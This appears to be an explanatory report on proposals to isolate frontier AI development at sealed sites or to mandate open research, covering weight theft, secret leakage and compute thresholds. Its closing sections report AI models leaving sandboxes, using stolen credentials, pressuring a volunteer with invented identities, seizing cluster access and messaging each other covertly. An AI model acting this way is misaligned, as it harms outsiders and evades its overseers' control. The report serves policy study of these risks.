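# Confining frontier AI development to isolated sites or requiring open research: the proposals and the arguments for and against

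## What is being proposed, and why now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, known as AI labs, do nearly all of this work. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the West, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These companies still mostly decide where to build their models, who can see their research and how tightly to guard it. During 2026, a growing number of researchers and legislators have asked governments to take over some of these decisions. Their proposals range from sealed research sites that staff may not freely leave, to government examiners inside companies, to a legal duty to publish nearly everything except the finished models. Meanwhile, officials in Washington have begun to treat at least one lab as a security risk itself.

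### How a lab makes a frontier model

Developing a model begins with research. Staff at a lab, with a great deal of help from its existing models, think of a better design or way of preparing the data and try it in small experiments. They then use what works in a training run. Thousands of specialised chips pass text and other data through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by a tiny amount each time. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and for behaving as the lab wants. The result is a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. If the model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, the file takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

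Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of the chips. Researchers measure the total compute used in training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every fragment of text, so training that trillion-weight model on twenty trillion fragments would take about 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers often use FLOP to separate frontier models from ordinary ones.

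Most of the chips sit in data centres that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) compares in size to small cities, each using as much electricity as a power plant produces. The researchers mostly work elsewhere, logging in from ordinary offices and going home in the evening. This is one reason why proposals to confine the researchers and the chips to the same site would change so much.

Besides the weights, a lab guards its algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models. A thief who wants the weights has to move a very large file, and a lab can watch for that or limit outgoing traffic. But many algorithmic secrets are short enough to remember, so an employee who changes jobs can take them along without copying anything. Labs also keep quiet about their training data, their failed experiments and, often for months, what their unreleased models can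 do.

### The three families of proposal

One group of proposals would confine frontier AI development to sites approved by a government or an international body. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes a strict version in the supplements to *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan it published in July 2026. In this version, researchers and auditors may not leave the data centre or send information out. In a looser version, they can come and go across a physical and digital security boundary, where guards and machines check people and data.

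The group lists those designs as options but recommends Plan A, which would open the research up. Under what the group calls total research transparency, nearly all frontier research would be public immediately, while the model weights would stay secured. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, gives the rule of thumb that everyone can see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski also wants more openness, arguing that safety comes from many people finding errors. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complains that scientists can now reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies.

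Other proposals of this kind would open the labs to the government but not to the public. The mildest, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested in October, would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes putting independent examiners inside the companies, as federal supervisors already work inside large banks and nuclear plants. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September goes further still. It would give a new federal department complete access to the labs' digital and physical infrastructure, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.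 One option from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, is a mixed design that combines auditors inside the labs with a rule that companies spend perhaps a quarter of their compute on safety work and publish nearly all the code and results.

The last group of proposals treats the lab itself as the threat, and here governments have acted more than they have proposed. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the White House put export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both for several weeks.

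### Who may see in, and what may get out

These measures determine who may see into a lab and what may leave it, whether that is weights, ideas, people or a running AI system. The two questions are separate. A resident examiner may see everything in a lab without any of it being made public. Plan A would let the whole world read the research but keep the weights in guarded data centres, which makes it both the most open proposal on the list and a fairly strict form of confinement for the hardware.

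| Proposal | Who may see in | What may get out |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed site | Researchers and auditors who stay on site | Weights, and only to data centres that run inference |
| Site with a checkpoint | Researchers and auditors who come and go | Weights to inference data centres, redacted reports, and whatever people remember |
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Nearly all research; weights only to guarded inference data centres |
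| Published safety work | Auditors; the public, for the safety share of compute | Nearly all code and results from that share |
| Resident examiners | Independent examiners | No general release of research |
| New federal department with permits | The department, with complete access | Advanced systems only after federal approval |
| Export controls on a lab's models | Nobody new | No access to the models for foreign nationals |

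The supply-chain designation has no row because it answers neither question. It concerns whose products the military will rely on.

Supporters of these measures worry about different things. The simplest worry is that a rival or a foreign state will steal a model's weights. It would then have the model without paying to train it, and could use it to speed up a covert project, meaning secret AI development that breaks a ban or an agreement. Another worry is that users with bad intentions will misuse a model, which requires no theft. IFP, a Washington think tank, points to research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

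Loss of control means a model acts against its developers' wishes and they fail to notice or stop it. A race between companies makes this more likely, because a lab that pauses to check its work may fall behind one that does not.

Another concern is private power. If a lab keeps its best models for internal use, it may pull far ahead of everyone else. The AI Futures Project fears that a tiny group could then gain sole control of superintelligence, AI that is much better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The same worry leads some people to favor public ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues for turning both companies into government agencies.

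Much of the disagreement over sites and openness is about which of these dangers to put first. Someone who mainly fears theft will want few people to see the research, while someone who mainly fears private power will want many people to see it.

### Why the debate grew in 2026

In 2026, AI models began to do much of the labs' own research work. In June, Anthropic described how far this had gone at the company. According to Fortune (2026), its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, perhaps faster with each generation, and called for a global mechanism that could slow or pause development.

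Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports doubts about the company's warning. The magazine also found that the company gave few specifics about the mechanism. The code figures are a weak measure because a lab can ship eight times as much code without learning eight times as much, and deciding which experiment to run is a different skill from programming it.

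IFP reviewed better evidence on both skills. It found that the length of software tasks models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every seven months. On choosing what to try, it cites a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. A single project with two people in the comparison is weak evidence about research in general, but it concerns the part of the job that many expected humans to keep longest.

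It is harder to tell whether any of this has made AI progress faster overall. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend. But as of August, the independent research group Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up in its benchmarks. Even a clear speed-up would not show that automated research caused it. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, while the research organisation METR, using a simple forecast, projects that AI will do over 99% of the tasks by 2032.

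Recent events gave the argument more momentum than statistics alone would have. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration took on the role of gatekeeper for new models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that Hugging Face caught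 the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The incident matters to the debate over what may get out of a lab because it involved no spy or departing employee.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need the option to buy time, they argue, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the means of slowing down together do not exist. Their one request is that the US government support work with other countries on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

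They do not ask for a stop or a pause, for any company to slow down now, or for sealed sites or compulsory publication. The closest they come to either of the last two is saying that society could use the extra time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they don't explain what either would involve. Their request still bears on outside access, because rivals are unlikely to trust each other to slow down unless an outsider can check how each uses its compute.

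Published counts of the signatories differ because the list grew quickly. It had 1,134 names on the day of publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, more than 1,200 a day later, and 1,376 by 12 August, at least a quarter of them anonymous (Deseret News, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a tally by Andrew Trask from the first evening: 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of staff based on LinkedIn headcounts. Anthropic employees made up half of the tally. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior people in the labs are worried, but poor evidence of what the typical employee thinks.

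The signatories also want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, may become urgent. A colleague who signed as viemccoy opposes any stop. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, would start with more domestic transparency about training and how labs use their models internally. The loose wording let all of them sign, and critics have criticized it from two sides. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, called the text "softpedaling" and saw no use in security measures once self-improvement is properly under way. IFP objected that the letter contains no specific justification for its claims, and that "pacing" could mean almost any policy.

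Others have since tried to define the word. Lifland and colleagues dispute the premise that the tools are missing, at least within one country. They think the US government could order a pause today with little preparation, for instance by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development until the new department had rules in place, and would ban superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it little chance of passing in the Congress of the time. Amodei's list, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), includes evaluators embedded in the labs, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next, and government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House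 adviser, called that plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

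## How would AI development be confined to designated sites?

A designated site is a place where the law allows a kind of AI development that it forbids everywhere else. The first proposals, from 2023, had one site for the whole world. American writers then adapted the idea to a national project meant to beat China. In 2026 the AI Futures Project described a network of company data centres with American and Chinese inspectors inside, and worked out how tightly governments could seal them off.

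### Hogarth's island

In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the Financial Times in April 2023, Ian Hogarth proposed confining work on "God-like AI", roughly what others call superintelligence, to a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Experts could build such AI only at this facility, which Hogarth called "the Island", and all other attempts would be illegal. Companies could go on developing narrowly useful systems under something like drug regulation. Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, based this split on how governments control experiments on dangerous viruses much more strictly than new medicines.

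Hogarth set one condition for releasing AI from the island: "only when such AI were provably safe could they be commercialised 'off-island'". Nobody knows how to meet this condition. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and no one can yet prove from a model's weights that it will behave well. Taken literally, the condition means that no AI could leave the island until researchers learned how to prove it safe.

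Hogarth called the island a thought experiment and admitted it might sound like Jurassic Park, but argued that governments had taken the profit motive out of big science before, at the particle physics laboratory CERN. Hogarth also wrote that any such plan would need unusual political will and "an extraordinary amount of coordination between labs and nations". The essay gave governments until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the newest chips. No government took over frontier development by then, though Hogarth soon became chair of the British government's AI taskforce.

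### One laboratory for the whole world

Six months later, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international institution based on a similar idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. An international treaty would create the consortium, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions, and member states would support it jointly. It would be the only body in the world allowed to train advanced AI.

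Everywhere else, members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would start with cloud companies, which rent chips to most AI developers and already track the size of their customers' training runs. Each member would order the cloud companies on its territory to refuse runs above that limit, and members would check on one another. Because developers can avoid the cloud by buying their own chips, members would later have to track advanced chips and stop exporting them to non-member countries.

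Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, adds a second, lower line called the danger threshold. A company could train a model between the two lines only after giving a regulator positive evidence that the risk was acceptably low. Below the danger threshold, it could carry on as before. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators do with reactor builders. But Miotti concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to provide such evidence, so a strict regulator might refuse everything between the two lines too.

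The consortium would recruit from all its member states. Hausenloy and colleagues want background checks, continuing scrutiny of employees' private lives, and work divided so that few people see the whole project. Staff would sign secrecy agreements, face prison for breaking them, and be barred from similar projects after leaving. The computers would have no link to the internet, and the site would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Researchers could eventually leave with what they remember, and the consortium would rely on the law to stop them from disclosing it.

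Results would have to pass a review before anyone outside, including scientists in member states, could see them. This would apply even to safety research, because outsiders could use some of it to build more powerful models. For example, if the consortium found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model that people could understand better, someone outside could apply the method to the largest existing model and get a much more powerful one. The consortium would therefore first release scientific results from specialised systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It would release general-purpose systems later, if it judged them safe, and members would share the profits.

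Hausenloy and colleagues think that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a single one, and they see no technical need to put everyone in one place, because AI researchers can work remotely. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which would be less secure. The case for a single building therefore depends on controlling what gets out. They do not address whether governments could be persuaded to accept any of this.

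### Where the compute line would fall

A rival draft treaty from 2023, by Tolga Bilge, would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), only this laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later drafted a stricter treaty. Under its *Article IV* (If Anyone Builds It), countries could train models freely only below 10^22 FLOP, and an international agency could allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP only as special exceptions approved by two thirds of its executive council.

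The table below compares these thresholds with two from ordinary legislation. The last column applies the six-operations rule, assuming twenty trillion fragments of training text.

| Training compute | What happens above this line | Largest model below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | An international agency must approve the run (*Article IV*) | About 80 million weights |
| 10^23 FLOP | Only the Joint AI Safety Laboratory may develop the model | About 800 million weights |
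| 10^24 FLOP | Only MAGIC may develop the model | About 8 billion weights |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU law presumes a "systemic risk" | About 80 billion weights |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Nobody may develop the model (Bilge's treaty) | About 200 billion weights |
| 10^26 FLOP | Developers had to report to the US government until January 2025 | About 800 billion weights |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models, but Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. This is 38 times MAGIC's limit and 380 times the threshold at which the Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over. Training a trillion-weight model on the amount of text assumed in the table would take more than 100 times the compute MAGIC allows. The leading models of late 2026 are almost certainly well above MAGIC's limit too.

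In 2023 Miotti could describe 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT and present the limit as a way to slow the next generation of models. Today the same limit would stop companies from training replacements for products they already sell. Most AI projects may still fall below the limit, since most are small, but the products that most people use would not. Under Bilge's upper limit, the joint laboratory could study models that others had already built, but it could not train one as large as Meta's from 2024. A ban on training also would not remove existing models from use. Meta put the weights of Llama 3.1 online, and anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model.

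Governments could raise the limits to fit current models, but the designers expected to lower them. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs over time to compensate. A limit of 10^26 FLOP today would spare many existing products, but it would also let anyone with better methods train stronger ones. The 2023 limits are out of date, and a government setting new ones would have to decide whether to freeze AI at roughly its present level or push it back, which the old proposals could leave vague.

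Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count only the compute used in the first stage of training or to include later rounds of training and the compute used to run the model. A rule that covered only the first stage would give labs a reason to shift effort to later stages.

### National projects

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a national "Manhattan Project-like program" so that the United States would win the race to AGI. Hogarth, by contrast, wanted a closed site so that nobody would have to race.

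*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyses what a project under direct government control might look like, without recommending one. The government might not have to outlaw private development, because the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of goods needed for national defence. The project could perhaps take so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers and policy experts disagree about whether the act allows this. A board of technical experts with authority from Congress would approve or refuse each new training run, and both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause. The project could also abandon rapid development if the evidence suggested that it could not control the result.

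*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, concludes that the United States should build new sites in sparsely populated areas, for instance in the middle of the country, where spies are easier to spot and an attack would kill fewer bystanders. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing over 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers, and visited a working data centre with some of them.

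Unlike ordinary data centres, these would need their servers well away from the inner and outer walls, because a computer gives off faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal what it is doing. The government would have to secure the supply of components as carefully as it does for fighter jets. This would be difficult, since data centre operators told Harris and Harris that some parts have only Chinese suppliers. Research would also move to secure facilities, because a microphone aimed at a city office can pick up a conversation about an algorithmic secret.

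Only vetted people could work at the sites. The vetting would cover relatives abroad and past travel, and monitoring would continue afterwards, possibly including inspections of personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris think that the government's ordinary security clearances are too slow and miss too much, so they would use private background checks as well. They also want a quicker way to clear foreigners. A senior researcher at one leading lab told them that well over half of the researchers there were born abroad, so restricting the project to American-born staff would cripple it.

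The Department of Energy would supervise security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while private companies did the technical work. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could run such fast-moving research itself, or pay for all of it. Technology companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Private investors would therefore keep funding the models and earn a return on any that the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, since investors have little reason to.

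Much of the evidence behind this design is hard to check because many of the witnesses are anonymous and the published version has long redactions. Harris and Harris report that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months. But they add that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the easiest versions of the attack, which supports better protection but not necessarily a new site. The argument for building new sites rests more on several unnamed teams' provisional conclusion that nobody can bring an existing data centre up to the required standard. Harris and Harris also accept that a government that acted late would have to upgrade existing buildings anyway.

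They also argue that the project would need more than physical security, including a counterintelligence team that actively disrupts Chinese AI projects from the first day. Both their site and MAGIC's would have fences and security checks, but MAGIC's neutral laboratory in Singapore is meant to calm the rivalry between the United States and China, while a secret American laboratory with an offensive arm would probably intensify it.

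### Inspected data centres

The AI Futures Project's Plan A starts from an agreement between the United States and China. In the accompanying scenario, they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Neither trusts the other, so each needs to see how the other uses its compute.

The US and Chinese governments would first establish where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten explains that only a few companies and factories make advanced chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The two governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check that they did. To find chips already in use, inspectors would check large data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through manufacturers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 15,000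 of every million unaccounted for.

A news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), calls the audited sites that would hold the tracked chips "whitesites". It adds that the technology for checking compliance without relying on trust would take one or two years to develop. The plan also assumes that it would take about ten years for anyone to build up a large amount of compute that inspectors could not trace.

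Unlike under MAGIC or a government project, technology companies would continue to own and run these data centres. Several companies might have buildings on the same campus, with auditors and monitoring devices from both countries in each building. Training a new frontier model would be legal only on such a campus, and the agreement would limit how fast companies could improve their methods. These rules cover where the chips may be and what they may be used for, but not how far the people who use them should be confined.

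### Researchers who go home, and researchers who stay

The AI Futures Project compares open research, which it prefers, with two designs for confining AI development. In the looser design, which it calls "filtered transparency", staff come and go across a security boundary, and American and Chinese auditors work inside it alongside the researchers. People may bring in any information, but only a few things may go out.

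Model weights leave the site for the data centres that serve users. Auditors also send out reports on what the models can do and what might be unsafe about them. Both governments must approve each report, and they may black out parts of it. Depending on how much they remove, the outside world could learn anything from very little to almost as much as it would from open research. Researchers also leave the site, at the end of a shift or a longer stay. The group expects most leaks of algorithmic secrets to happen this way, because guards can search researchers' bags but can't remove what they remember.

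The sealed design, "algorithmic security", closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site. Weights still go to the inference sites, but auditors can no longer send out reports, because someone could hide data in innocent-looking text and smuggle out parts of the weights over many reports.

This rule has drawbacks for the governments as well as for the residents. Auditors could not tell Washington or Beijing what was happening inside, so the two governments would have to trust them to decide whether a training run was safe. If the auditors made a mistake, or grew too friendly with the researchers they lived among, no one outside would be able to notice. The rule also needs an end date. A researcher who goes home after two years can still describe any method that is not yet obsolete, so the secrets are safe only if people stay as long as the secrets matter.

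The AI Futures Project rejects both designs mainly because a small group inside the boundary would have to find every flaw in the argument that a new model is safe, without help from outside scientists. It also considers full protection of algorithmic secrets extremely difficult, and expects some to leak even from the sealed version. It regards bad decisions by governments and companies as a greater danger than secret projects that use leaked methods.

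One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed instead that only researchers with security clearances learn about advanced methods. Passing those methods on would be a serious crime, and China and the United States would each keep officials and researchers in the other's labs at all times. The reader saw slower research as most of the benefit. Another commenter pointed out that if the researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it, and each could run it in secret. This weakness applies to any jointly inspected site. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, replied to the first reader that limits on what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

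### Separate sites for development and inference

In every version of the AI Futures Project's proposal that allows new models, companies develop them in one set of data centres and run them for users in another. Without this separation, the public could hardly use AI, because it is hard to seal a development site that exchanges messages with millions of people.

An inference site can accept requests from anyone because its role is narrow. It may send out only verified answers from approved models, and the model weights must stay on site. Operators may not train anything there, so a dangerous new model cannot be created where the checks are lighter.

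A development site needs much closer supervision, because people there can change the models. The AI Futures Project worries most about an intelligence explosion driven by recursive self-improvement, so AI systems that help with AI research would have to run at the development site under special controls, rather than at an inference site with ordinary chatbots. Inspectors could then concentrate on a limited number of campuses and leave most everyday use private. Inference sites would still have to record risky work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry those records to the development sites by hand, so that safety researchers could study them without a data connection between the sites.

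Training and inference overlap in practice. When a model learns by trial and error, it first generates many answers to a problem, which is inference, and its weights are then adjusted. A company could generate the answers at an inference site and adjust the weights on hidden chips. Inspectors would therefore have to check what happens to the answers as well as which model produced them.

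## What would isolation prevent, and what would it not?

Isolation cuts the routes between a development site and the rest of the world, including cables, storage devices and researchers going home. It helps most against dangers that depend on those routes, such as theft, and least against faults in the model itself.

### Theft of model weights

A sealed site makes it harder to reach the computers that hold a model's weights and to get the weights, which are a large file, out of the building. Hackers abroad can't log in to a network with no outside connection, so they have to recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before it arrives. Guards can also search people for storage devices.

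A site that stays connected to the outside can still limit how fast data leaves. For the development sites in its open design, the AI Futures Project suggests capping outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. At that speed, the two-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model would take 23 days to leave, even if the thief used all the allowed bandwidth. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut that to about six days. The cap helps only if guards notice the theft within that time.

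How much protection a lab needs depends on who wants the weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each is based on the strongest kind of attack that a lab at that level could probably hold off.

| Level | Strongest attack the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
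| SL3 | Operations by crime syndicates, or theft by insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The team also distinguished 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The levels describe what a lab can withstand, so a fence alone does not place a lab at any particular level. A state could still steal the weights from a remote, guarded campus in a routine operation if someone had tampered with the campus's chips at the factory.

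Labs do not publish their security levels, but none is likely to be at SL5, the top level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns SL5 into 43 specific requirements and aims for that protection by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because labs must plan those years ahead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

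There is little public evidence that any lab has reached SL4 either. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard did not cover state programs that targeted the company with novel attacks or recruited insiders. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A rule keeping weights inside data centres would fix that without confining anyone to an isolated site.

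A sealed development site protects only the copies it holds. Other copies run in the data centres that serve users, and a thief will choose the least secure of these centres. A government that wanted SL5 protection for a public model would have to pay for it everywhere the model runs. Rivals could still learn from the model without stealing it, by training their own models on its answers.

### Leakage of algorithmic secrets

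Algorithmic secrets are much harder to keep. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found 44 kinds of attack on them and drew up a matching set of five levels. They note that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to give a method away.

The researchers' lowest two security levels mostly extend what well-run companies already do. The third adds formal classification and controls on insiders. At the top two, labs could need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some of this might take government support and years of preparation. So these researchers, who have studied the problem most closely, come close to proposing an isolated site, at least for secrets that a leading state badly wants. They don't say which secrets deserve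 that much protection.

The RAND team's main principle, however, is compartmentalisation, which means that each person learns only what their work requires. Isolating a site does not do this. If everyone inside can discuss everything, a single spy can collect all of it, as Soviet informants at Los Alamos showed during the wartime atomic bomb project. But compartmentalisation would also leave fewer people able to check whether a new model is safe, which is already the main weakness of a closed site.

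The AI Futures Project has tried to put numbers on the leaks. It estimates the share of algorithmic progress that would escape to outsiders under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share that would leak |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency (researchers come and go) | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security (researchers stay on site) | About 14% |

To make these estimates, the group judged how much algorithmic progress comes from ideas, how much comes from improvements to very large datasets, and how much would get out under each arrangement. People can publish or remember an idea, such as a better design for a model. The datasets are too large to memorise, and the group would keep them secret even under its open proposal, so it expects a third of progress to stay inside even when nearly all research is public.

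It calls the results very rough best guesses, says that its members are not security experts, and invites security experts to make their own forecasts. It especially wants forecasts of how quickly secrets would leak, which its own figures leave out. Speed matters because a covert project gains far more from a method that leaks in three weeks than in three years.

The guesses are still useful for comparing the designs. They imply that putting researchers behind a checkpoint reduces the leak by 20 percentage points compared with publishing nearly everything, and that making them stay reduces it by another 33. If that is roughly right, a government that only adds a checkpoint loses most of the benefits of openness, and almost half of what researchers discover still gets out. A government that cares enough about algorithmic secrets to close its sites would have good reason to confine the staff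 too, despite the drawbacks.

The group says only that algorithmic secrets would "maybe" be safe from a top-priority state operation, even in the sealed design. Its main defence against leaks is to limit how many new methods anyone develops.

### Models that act outside their limits

AI developers usually test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, tools and networks the model can reach. Several sandboxes and tests failed to contain models in 2026, for different reasons.

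In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by models against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. But it warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert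 people.

Nine runs in 43 is not a reliable rate, because most of the actions came from one long episode. Mistakes in some of the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. In other runs, however, the model went outside its permitted limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the task within them.

AISI stresses that no model broke out of its sandbox. The testers had left internet access on, and a site without an internet connection would have prevented all 19 actions. Working without a connection would also have made the test less informative, since real attackers have internet access. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default for such tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

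OpenAI's models, by contrast, got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed. The test computers behind the Hugging Face break-in had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that did, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The first unintended connection came on 26 May, during training. One team saw some of this activity that month, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant. They had the service rebuilt, but the models were out again by 8 July. OpenAI learned the full story only after an alert on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first connection.

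Anthropic's model Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in four tests after being told that it had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that had left the tests connected to the internet. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records and the fourth in a set that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The earliest case dated from January and went unnoticed until August.

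Physical isolation would have protected the outsiders in all these cases. It is also easier to verify than software settings, because an inspector can see whether a cable leaves the building. But a development site needs a steady supply of software and data, and the AI Futures Project's closed designs put no limit on what may come in. If they arrive over an ordinary network link, the site has the same kind of weak point as OpenAI's test environment. To avoid this, it would need equipment that physically passes data in only one direction, or people who carry the data in by hand.

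Isolation also would not protect the systems inside a site from the models running there. Before OpenAI stopped them, its models gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and found ways to pass messages to one another when they were supposed to work alone. On a sealed campus where AI systems do much of the research, models that did the same could interfere with experiments, or with the tools used to monitor the models, without sending anything off the site.

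### What the weakened-sandbox tests add

Anthropic also tests whether its models will leave a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a set of routine tasks in sandboxes that the company has deliberately weakened. Something outside each sandbox would help the model finish its task, and the test records whether the model tries to reach it.

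The newest models do much better than Mythos 5, though how much better depends on the measure. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports results from more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 types of sandbox. On the strictest measure, which counts only cases where the model used outside resources without a reasonable justification, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models, including Mythos 5.2. But the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

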